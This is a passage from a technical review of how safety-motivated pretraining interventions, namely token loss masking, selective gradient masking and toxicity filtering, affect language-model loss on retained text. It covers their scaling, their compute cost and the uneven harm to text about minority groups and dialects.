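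StepFun could have made the comparison with the models it trained to test changes to its training data. These had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token, and StepFun measured their perplexity on held-out text. It found that smaller models were less reliable guides to full-scale results, partly because they could not memorise rare patterns. By training two of the 30-billion-parameter models, one with labels and one without, StepFun could have measured the penalty at almost four times the total parameter count of the largest MeCo model.

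## Whether precise cuts spare the rest: loss masking and gradient masking

Conditional training still teaches the model to write unwanted text, and document filtering also removes harmless sentences. Loss masking is meant to avoid both problems. Gradient masking, a newer method, lets flagged text change only a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training.

Rathi and Radford come closest to a scaling study of the loss penalty from these cuts. They tested document filtering and two forms of loss masking at six model sizes, but the ratios they report cover only medicine, the subject they excluded. Evidence about the loss penalty itself is less direct or comes from experiments at a single model size.

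### Removing medicine at six model sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61, 113, 224 and 521 million parameters, and with about 1 billion and 1.8 billion, each on a compute-optimal number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials with ordinary web text, even 1.8-billion-parameter models had learned too little medicine to do well on medical tests. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical biochemistry, so the boundary between medicine and biology separates closely related topics.

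To label single tokens, they started with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. Labelling all the training text this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate the labels. It combines two small language models that read the text in opposite directions, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computing depending on the words on both sides.

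On medical text, the gap between treated and untreated models widened with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the equal-loss compute ratio was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal, the variant of masking that uses placeholders. Compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an untreated model of 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one of 22 million. The smallest untreated model has 61 million parameters, so the higher ratio seems to depend on extrapolating the loss curve below that size. Even a large extrapolation error would leave the ratio for token removal far above the ratio for document filtering.

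### The penalty on biology and other subjects

Rathi and Radford plot losses on their two collections of retained text, biology articles and general academic papers, but give no figures for the gap at any model size. They comment on the slope of the loss curves only for medicine, where loss falls more slowly with compute in the treated models. A similar slowdown on retained text would probably have deserved comment too, but they could easily have left a gap of a few hundredths of a nat unmentioned when the effect on medicine was so large.

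The lost-quantity formula gives a rough estimate of the penalty from masking. Suppose masking leaves out 20% of the tokens, the share Rathi and Radford used when they compared classifiers, and those tokens would have helped the model learn retained subjects as much as any others. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the penalty is 0.084 nats at 61 million parameters, 0.038 at 521 million and 0.024 at 1.8 billion. The equal-loss compute ratio stays at about 1.25.

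Medical text probably teaches a model less about philosophy than the average web page does, and more about biology. The penalty should therefore be smaller than this estimate on distant subjects and perhaps larger on close ones. Multiple-choice tests of the 1.8-billion-parameter models fit that pattern. Token-level filtering slightly lowered scores on biology but had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. In a single training run, the filtered models also answered general instructions very slightly worse than the untreated model did. These tests are too coarse to rule out a penalty of 0.02 nats. Rathi and Radford ran them only at the largest size because their smaller models did too badly for the scores to mean much.

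The test texts have had stray medical tokens removed, so they also don't test how well a model predicts non-medical text that follows medical text. A court report, for example, may describe an injury and then return to the law. A model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens has never seen such a description as context for the legal text that follows, so it may predict that text worse. Loss masking should avoid this problem because it keeps the medical tokens in the context.

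### How much text to mask

Rathi and Radford varied the score above which they excluded text from the training of 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medicine, models trained with token-level filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

Medical words are scattered across the collection. Only about 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens, while 37% are more than one-tenth medical. A document filter strict enough to catch most of this material must also discard much other text. A token-level filter can remove a paragraph about antibiotics from an article on farming and keep the rest.

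Precision depends on the classifier as well as on the unit of text. Rathi and Radford compared several classifiers, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate ones produced models that better combined high loss on medicine with low loss on other subjects. Since the number of masked tokens was the same, the difference came from which tokens the classifier chose.

In another experiment, they trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. More aggressive masking raised the loss on retained text. Again they give no figures, but the lost-quantity formula suggests that at 521 million parameters, masking 3% of the tokens would add about 0.005 nats and masking 50% would add about 0.13.

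Rathi and Radford are still optimistic about aggressive masking in large models. They argue that a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the rest, and that a large enough model can learn the retained subjects from what remains. In their plots of medical loss against retained loss, the aggressively masked models moved towards the best available trade-offs as they grew.

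That movement does not show that the loss penalty shrinks, because the plots compare models at the same retained loss, whatever their size. Suppose an aggressively masked model of 500 million parameters matches the retained loss of an untreated model of 300 million. If its medical loss is much higher, it will look excellent on such a plot, even though it needed 200 million extra parameters and the text to train them.

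### Why masked tokens still use compute

Training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes two, and the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes four. Masking a token removes its error at the end of the forward pass, so training still does nearly all of this work.

The forward pass has to include the masked token because later tokens use it as context. If the model predicts "so we walked" badly after an insult, the cause may partly be how it represented the insult, so the backward pass also sends a correction through the insult's tokens. The model therefore learns something from masked tokens, but less than from ordinary ones, for about the same compute. Document filtering avoids this waste because a deleted document is never processed and another can take its place.

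Special software can recover part of the compute. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (Chai et al., 2026) presents a system called Centrifuge, which multiplies smaller matrices in place of large ones full of zeros. In tests on models of 1.1 billion to 40 billion parameters, with half of the tokens masked, it cut the time for the backward pass by up to 49.9% and total training time by up to 34.7%. The total saving is close to the most one could hope for, about a third, because the backward pass makes up two-thirds of the operations and masking half of the tokens can at best halve it.

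By the same reasoning, a filter that masks 20% of tokens would save about 13% of compute, lowering the equal-loss compute ratio from 1.25 to about 1.08. But a system can skip the whole backward pass for a masked token only if it stops sending gradients through that position, and training then no longer shapes how the model represents flagged words. This may suit a developer who wants the model to know nothing about a subject, but it would not suit one who wants it to recognise insults without producing them.

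### Masking insults in a one-billion-parameter model

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) pursue that second aim in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They report the perplexities missing from the medical experiments, but only at one model size. They took an almost finished checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, mixing in 212 million tokens (about 5% of the total) of Reddit discussions that had failed a toxicity filter.

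A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into 97 million non-toxic tokens, 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones. In the masked version, Wang and colleagues removed the loss on the possibly and definitely toxic tokens, which made up just under 3% of all tokens. In another version, they penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, using the unlikelihood objective from Korbak and colleagues' experiments. They left out the possibly toxic tokens because penalising them had made the model slightly worse.

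They ran each version three times and measured perplexity on unseen text from Dolma, the model's original training data, and on unseen non-toxic Reddit documents. The table's last column converts the Reddit perplexities into differences in loss from a model trained normally on all the data.

| Treatment of the Reddit text | Perplexity on Dolma | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit | Loss difference on Reddit (nats) |
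|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all of it | 10.83 | 17.41 | 0 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 10.82 | 17.19 | −0.013 |
| Loss masking | 10.82 | 17.14 | −0.016 |
| Unlikelihood training | 10.83 | 17.91 | +0.028 |

The differences on Dolma are within the reported error of 0.03 points of perplexity, or about 0.003 nats. The measurement is sensitive, but the test is easy to pass because the model had nearly finished training when masking began. Training on 4 billion tokens at the end of a long run could hardly have changed its general ability much under any of the methods, and the experiment would not reveal a penalty that builds up over a whole run. Wang and colleagues chose this design because they lacked compute, and they suggest training from scratch as future work.

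On non-toxic Reddit text, the masked model did better than one that learned from every token, so the penalty for masking was negative. This is probably due in part to the test documents, which are all non-toxic and so give an advantage to a model that predicts fewer insults. The masked model also matched the one trained only on the non-toxic sentences, which suggests that keeping insults as context did not harm its predictions of ordinary text.

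Unlikelihood training raised the loss by 0.028 nats even though it penalised fewer than 1% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. The damage is again to harmless text similar to the excluded text, and a test on Dolma alone would not have shown it.

A smaller experiment suggests that masking can still hinder learning from the surrounding words. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short passages about invented authors, masking only the authors' names. When asked about the authors, the masked model gave fully correct answers to 20.8% of questions, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on every token, although both had read the same facts. Perhaps training a model to predict a name from the facts before it helps it connect the two, and masking removes that training. The passages are few and full of names, so the effect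 in pretraining is likely to be much weaker.

### Confining biology to parameters that can be deleted

Token labels are never perfect, and the model still learns from the sections that a classifier misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses selective gradient masking to address this, controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns.

Language models of the usual design consist of a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a layer of hidden units, which process each token separately. Shilov and colleagues set aside a few heads and units in every block for the excluded subject. The remaining parameters form the main part of the network. Training then depends on the label of the text:

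- **Text labelled as excluded** passes through the whole network, but training updates only the dedicated parameters. It computes the changes for the main part and then sets them to zero.
- **Text labelled as retained** passes through the network with the dedicated parameters set to zero, so the main part learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

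After training, the developer permanently sets the dedicated parameters to zero. If the method has worked, this removes most of the model's knowledge of the excluded subject.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia with a model of 254 million parameters. The excluded subject was biology, whose articles make up 3.7% of the tokens. They treated a random tenth of the other text as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.

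Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two document filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the untreated one, with other articles replacing the deleted ones. To convert losses into compute, they trained untreated models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a power law. They report the share of the treated model's compute that was wasted. The table restates those shares as equal-loss compute ratios, where a value below 1 means the treated model did better than the untreated one.

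| Method | Culture, geography and history | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Strict filter | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1.05 | 1.6 |

On general subjects, gradient masking wasted about 5% of the compute (Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6%). The filters did better than no treatment because they replaced biology with more text on the other subjects. Replacing 3.7% of the tokens gives the model only about 4% more of the other text, yet the weak filter helped as much as 10% more compute would have. Some of the difference may be error in the fit. A model this small may also have been using capacity on biology that it could otherwise use for history, in which case the gain should shrink in larger models.

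For a developer choosing between the methods, the weak filter is a better baseline for gradient masking than an untreated model. Gradient masking takes about 16% more compute than the weak filter to reach the same loss on general subjects. With gradient masking, the model still has to process the biology articles, which change only parameters that the developer later deletes.

The penalty is much larger on the neighbouring subjects. Even the model trained with the weak filter, which kept every article on medicine and chemistry, needed 8% more compute than an untreated model to reach the same loss, although it trained on more of those articles. This is direct evidence that the excluded text helps a model learn about the retained subjects, and that more text on those subjects did not make up for its removal.

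Gradient masking needed 60% more, possibly because of the same property that protects it from missing labels. Shilov and colleagues found, in a smaller model, that unlabelled text on the excluded subject mostly changed the dedicated parameters, even though nothing in the training procedure required this. An article on infection overlaps a good deal with biology, so the model may also store part of what it learns from it in the dedicated parameters. Deleting those parameters would then remove knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

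The penalty depends heavily on how the masking works. An earlier method, gradient routing, blocks the corrections partway through the backward pass, which also disturbs the updates to other parameters. In the same Wikipedia test, the model trained with gradient routing finished with about the same loss that the weak filter's model had reached only 20% of the way through training. Less strict versions of the new method lowered the loss on retained text but left more biology knowledge in the model.

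### Why lower leakage does not mean a lower penalty

Shilov and colleagues do report a trend with model size, and it is favourable, but it concerns leakage: how much a model learns from excluded text that the labels missed. They measured it with models of 8 million to 64 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the excluded text. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Leakage is then

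(Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens seen in training)

The training data for one 64-million-parameter model included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage, the second count as a share of the first, was 0.7%. Leakage fell consistently as model size increased across the four sizes.

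Both parts of this fraction are about Spanish, so it doesn't measure the loss penalty on English. A model could exclude Spanish perfectly and still predict English badly, because it had lost half its useful parameters or because masking had disrupted its training. The leakage results therefore support the claim that gradient masking excludes text better in larger models, but they don't show whether the loss penalty on English grows or shrinks with scale.

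The English comparison covers only the largest of these models. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, its final English loss was about the same as a filtered model's after 80% of training. This suggests a shortfall equivalent to at least a fifth of training, because the filtered model had not yet finished its learning-rate schedule and a completed run of that length would have reached a lower loss.

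Comparing this figure with the 5% from the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model doesn't establish that the penalty falls with size. The two experiments used different baselines, and Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens in the stories, compared with 3.7% for biology in Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues also kept the number of dedicated hidden units at 64 in all four story models, so the share of the network they deleted fell from one unit in eight to one in 32. A larger model trained on real text might need more dedicated units for the excluded subject, and the developer would then have to delete more of the network.

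## Whether removed text helps with the rest: toxicity filtering

Filtering out toxic text makes a model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages, unless the filter is very strict. This may be because toxic text differs from other text mainly in tone, and a polite page often covers the same facts as an abusive one. Removing biology, by contrast, made a model worse at predicting text about medicine because the two subjects share facts. But toxicity filters also remove a lot of text that isn't toxic, and most of the harm is to the model's predictions of text about the people and subjects it covers.

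### Filtering the training text of a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They used Perspective API to give every document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, then removed those that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Every model trained for 300,000 steps of 256 sequences each, so filtering reduced the variety of the text but not the amount of training. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets.

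The table gives the loss in nats on C4 documents that score below 0.1, C4 documents that score 0.5 or more, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Documents kept | Low-toxicity C4 | High-toxicity C4 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, no filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Filter at 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Filter at 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
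| Filter at 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 417 million parameters, no filter | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

The filter at 0.1 gives the clearest measure of the loss penalty, because the low-toxicity test set contains the kind of document this filter keeps. The filter removed 43% of the documents and raised the loss on that test set by only 0.02 nats. That increase is equivalent to making the model about 9% smaller, if we interpolate between the two unfiltered models with parameters on a logarithmic scale.

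On Wikipedia, the same filter raised the loss by 0.10 nats, equivalent to making the model almost a third smaller. Wikipedia articles are rarely abusive, but many cover wars, crimes and persecution, and web pages on those subjects may often score above 0.1. Some of the Wikipedia articles might fail the filter too, so part of the increase may be intended. Either way, a test on only the mildest web pages would have missed most of it.

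The strictest filter does much worse, raising loss on low-toxicity text by 0.17 nats. Part of that rise reflects a mismatch between the training and test data. Of the C4 documents that score below 0.1, about 63% score above 0.05, so the strictest filter would have removed most of this test set.

Very little of the removed text is toxic by the usual standard, a score of 0.5 or more. Only 0.6% of C4's documents meet it, so the filter at 0.1 removed about 70 documents for each one that did. Filtering this strictly made the model less likely to produce toxic text, but with diminishing returns. Given a non-toxic prompt and 25 attempts, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation 44% of the time. The three filters lowered this to 28%, 20% and 17%. Tightening the filter from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the rate by three more percentage points, while the increase in loss on Wikipedia grew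 from 0.10 to 0.27 nats.

Welbl and colleagues filtered the training text for only one model size, so their results don't show how the penalty changes with scale. Prabhumoye and colleagues trained filtered models at three sizes, but the benchmark differences were too small to interpret.

### Who bears the penalty

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled, and the labels are biased. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two causes. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" or "Muslim" with toxicity. A filter built on such a classifier removes harmless text by and about these groups.

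Welbl and colleagues looked for the effect in their filtered models, using Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among the ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model's loss was higher on the tweets in African-American English (5.53 nats) than on those in White-Aligned English (4.77 nats), and filtering widened this gap.

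Average loss on C4 would not reveal this, because African-American English makes up only 0.07% of C4's documents. Suppose a filter left the model guessing at random among its 32,000 tokens whenever it met the dialect. Its loss on that text would rise from about 5.5 nats to 10.4. If the documents are of average length and as hard to predict as the tweets, its average loss on C4 would rise by only about 0.003 nats, which might not show in a table that rounds losses to two decimal places.

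Even measuring the loss separately for each group can understate the harm. Welbl and colleagues show this for a filter that checks a finished model's output. Suppose the model keeps generating until a text passes, and the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce the probability of a text to no less than ε times its original value. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most

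(−ln ε) / n

If a filter on a model's output rejects 99 of every 100 texts about women, the loss on such a text rises by at most −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Over 500 tokens, that is only about 0.009 nats per token, even though these texts have almost disappeared from the output. The same bound applies to a model that has perfectly learned a training set filtered this way. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence that filtering has harmed a group, but a small gap doesn't rule out harm.

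The earlier *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that several detoxified versions of GPT-2 had about the same average perplexity on general web text as the original, and concludes that lower toxicity did not weaken the model.

Xu and colleagues tested similar methods on GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters), but separated the test text by dialect and subject. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity during generation. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English, a rise of 0.74 nats, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities, a rise of 1.46 nats. Another method, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on tweets with the same meaning in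 White-Aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

These methods act on finished models and are much harsher than a pretraining filter, so the numbers are a poor guide to how large a pretraining penalty would be. Part of the increase also arises because the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets. But the tweets in the two dialects match in meaning, so a difference in subject is unlikely to explain the gap between the dialects.

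None of these experiments measured the gap between groups at several model sizes. The gap could widen with scale for a rare dialect, for the same reason it could for rare facts. A less biased classifier could narrow the gap at any size.

### How much different filters remove, and about whom

The distribution of the penalty depends partly on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified people with Wikipedia pages and grouped them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning its members that a filter removed.

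| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia as the model | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
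| Quality filter, web text as the model | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word list used for C4 removed sentences about Western women almost twice as often as sentences about Western men, and for the fastText classifier the ratio was three to one. The quality filters removed far more text, but they removed sentences about men more often than sentences about women. Perspective API treated the four groups almost equally here, but it removed only about one sentence in 900. This doesn't contradict Welbl and colleagues' results, because they set much lower thresholds than usual and also tested dialects, which a count of famous names can't measure.

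C4 had already been filtered with the word list before Welbl and colleagues added their own filters. Their baseline, the "unfiltered" model, was therefore trained on data missing some text about women, so their results measure only the additional harm from their filters.

A better classifier could remove much less text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss it neutrally, such as news reports on riots or advice on preventing suicide. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of large web collections and topical pages 3.4% to 10.6%. If a filter removed only the toxic pages, having less data would barely raise the loss. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, removing 4.1% of a trillion training tokens without replacement raises it by about 0.001 nats.

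If the filter also removed the topical pages, having less data would still raise the loss by only about 0.005 nats. Missing their content would matter more, because those pages are where a model learns about addiction treatment, sexual health or the history of extremism without training on abuse.

Existing tools don't reliably separate toxic pages from harmless ones. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on 491 web pages labelled by experts. It flagged 51% of the toxic pages, and 20% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. GPT-4o, with a prompt tuned for the task, flagged 79% of the toxic pages, and 13% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Lowering a filter's threshold to catch more toxic pages will usually remove more harmless ones too.

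### Detoxifying finished models of up to 530 billion parameters

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that masked insults in OLMo 1B.) All the models were pretrained on the same English collection of 15 datasets. Retraining a large model from scratch several times would have been too expensive, so the team detoxified finished models by training them a little further on non-toxic text.

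Wang and colleagues compared two sources of non-toxic text. One was a set of 150,000 web documents from the least toxic 2% of a larger collection. For the other, each model wrote 100,000 documents from prompts that tend to produce harmless text, and the researchers kept the less toxic half. The models trained for three passes over either set. The table shows the models' perplexity on held-out text from the original pretraining collection, with the differences converted to nats.

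| Parameters | Before | After filtered web text | Loss difference (nats) | After self-generated text | Loss difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 17.76 | 17.97 | 0.012 | 19.55 | 0.096 |
| 357 million | 13.18 | 13.33 | 0.011 | 14.39 | 0.088 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.18 | 10.40 | 0.021 | 11.19 | 0.095 |
| 8.3 billion | 7.86 | 8.12 | 0.033 | 8.91 | 0.125 |
| 530 billion | 6.27 | 7.32 | 0.155 | 7.86 | 0.226 |

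Training on filtered web text raises the loss about 13 times as much at 530 billion parameters as at 126 million. Training on self-generated text raises perplexity by 1.79 points for the smallest model and 1.59 for the largest, but the increase in loss, measured in nats, more than doubles. After training on its own text, the 530-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.86, the same as the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model.

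Training on filtered web text also reduced toxicity less in the larger models. It cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 20 percentage points at 126 million parameters, but by only 10 at 530 billion. The effect on accuracy across nine benchmarks varied less consistently with model size. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points in the smallest model, rose by 0.4 at 1.3 billion parameters and fell by 1.2 in the largest.

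This is indirect evidence about pretraining, although at face value it is the clearest evidence that the penalty grows with scale. The models had already learned from the toxic text, whereas a model pretrained without it would have nothing to unlearn. The rise in loss measures how much the models forgot or distorted when they trained briefly on a narrow set of documents.

Another of their experiments suggests that the training method caused much of the increase. Wang and colleagues added small new layers, called adapters, to the two largest models and trained only those, stopping when toxicity was about as low as after training the whole model. With filtered web text, the loss difference at 530 billion parameters fell from 0.155 to 0.065 nats. With self-generated text it fell from 0.226 to 0.141, not much above the 0.122 nats measured with adapters at 8.3 billion. The non-toxic documents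 were the same, so a filter's effect on content can't explain the improvement. Overfitting probably contributed too, since training the largest model for five passes over its own text instead of three raised the loss difference to 0.43 nats.

The comparison also lacks a control for the further training itself. The untreated models received none, so the differences include any disruption from restarting training and switching to a small dataset. Training each model for as long on randomly chosen documents would have shown how much of the increase comes from selecting non-toxic ones.

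Wang and colleagues used the 1.3-billion-parameter model to test whether the higher loss comes mainly from toxic passages in the test text, where it would be intended. After training on self-generated text, the model's perplexity rose by 1.01 points on the full test set and by 0.88 on the least toxic 5%. They conclude that toxic documents account for some of the increase. But perplexity was lower on the less toxic text to begin with, and in nats the two increases are almost the same, at 0.095 and 0.093, so nearly all of the harm was to text they wanted to keep. For filtered web text, the loss difference fell somewhat more, from 0.021 nats on the full set to 0.016 on the least toxic tenth.

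They also found that perplexity rose more evenly across groups than in earlier studies. On Wikipedia sentences about people, training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own text raised perplexity by 1.6 points for Hispanic Americans and 1.2 for European Americans. In nats, the increases are 0.098 and 0.083, and rounding in the published perplexities could account for almost all of the difference. They found no noticeable gap between men and women, and did not test dialects. Perhaps the method has a milder effect because it keeps half of the generated text, while a strict filter would keep only a small fraction.

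### Adding toxic text instead of removing it

Removing toxic text may also weaken a model's ability to recognise it. Welbl and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier using the internal activity of the most strictly filtered model scored 0.73 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) likewise concludes that developers may have to choose between a model that identifies toxicity well and one that generates less of it. It adds that later fine-tuning reduces but does not eliminate the effects of such choices.

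Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, note that filtering in that study also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering. They reversed the experiment by adding toxic text to C4, a clean collection. The toxic text was posts from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme and abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with the one-billion-parameter OLMo design on each mixture.

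Adding 4chan text did not improve ordinary prediction. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the loss was 2.60 nats for the clean model and 2.62 for the model with 10% toxic text. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, adding the same amount of ordinary text would have lowered the loss by about 0.013 nats. Leaving 4chan out did not raise the loss at this model size and seems to have lowered it slightly, although 0.02 nats is a small difference when losses are rounded to two decimal places. If the spare-capacity argument is right, this benefit would shrink in larger models, but Li and colleagues trained only one size.

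Benchmark results were slightly different. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no toxic text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so more 4chan text meant less C4. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so it is a weak measure of knowledge for models of this size. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% throughout.

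Li and colleagues were more interested in how a model represents toxicity. Their starting point is that a network has to represent more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for them overlap. They define a feature's entanglement as

max |v_i · v_j|, over all other features j

where v_i and v_j are the directions of the two features, each scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with one of them or is its exact opposite. If toxicity is closely entangled with something harmless, suppressing one will disturb the other.

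They first trained a tiny network on sequences from three artificial sources. The network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so even a perfectly uniform arrangement would leave an entanglement of 0.43. When one source supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. This suggests that removing almost all of one kind of text can leave the model's representation of it poorly separated from other features.

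Results from the larger models offered some support. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% toxic text than for the clean one, and more of them were highly accurate.

This better representation made the model easier to correct after pretraining. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which, while the model generates text, shifts the activity of selected attention heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

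| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

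Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 nats in the model trained on toxic text and by 0.28 in the clean model. The larger increase would be surprising if toxicity were less entangled with everything else in the model trained on toxic text, but steering also reduced that model's toxicity much further. It is therefore fairer to compare the models at similar toxicity than at the same steering strength. Weak steering made the model trained on toxic text less toxic than medium steering made the clean model, and left it with a lower loss, 2.65 nats against 2.72. At lower toxicity the advantage is less clear. With medium steering, the model trained on toxic text had about the same loss as the strongly steered clean model and did much better on ToxiGen, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

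Li and colleagues also tried the toxicity labels of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which gave losses of 2.71 and 2.73 nats. These losses are 0.11 to 0.13 nats above the clean model's, more than ten times the penalty that Prabhumoye and colleagues had measured in a smaller model trained for much longer. Part of the gap may come from the format, if the test text lacked the labels used in training.

For a developer who plans to steer the model, the loss right after pretraining therefore doesn't show the full effect of filtering. The clean model started 0.02 nats ahead, but it needed stronger steering to reach a similar level of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and ended up 0.07 nats behind.

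## Whether a loss penalty shows at billions of parameters: safety-pretraining reports

The largest model that researchers have so far pretrained with a safety filter and then tested for loss on retained text has 1.8 billion parameters. Other projects have used larger models or much longer training runs, and their developers mostly conclude that general ability did not suffer. But they base this on question-answering benchmarks, and a model can get slightly worse at predicting text without giving noticeably fewer correct answers.

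### How small a gap a benchmark can reveal

If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 1,000-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their results are independent. Similar models get many of the same questions right and wrong, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/1000), or 1.4 points.

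How much a loss penalty lowers accuracy varies by test, but Gao and colleagues' metadata experiments give a rough idea. When they trained their ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion, its loss fell by about 0.023 nats and its average accuracy rose by one point. At that rate, a penalty of 0.01 nats would lower accuracy by about 0.4 points. To detect a drop that small at two standard errors, a developer would need about 50,000 questions, even if the models disagreed on only 20% of them.

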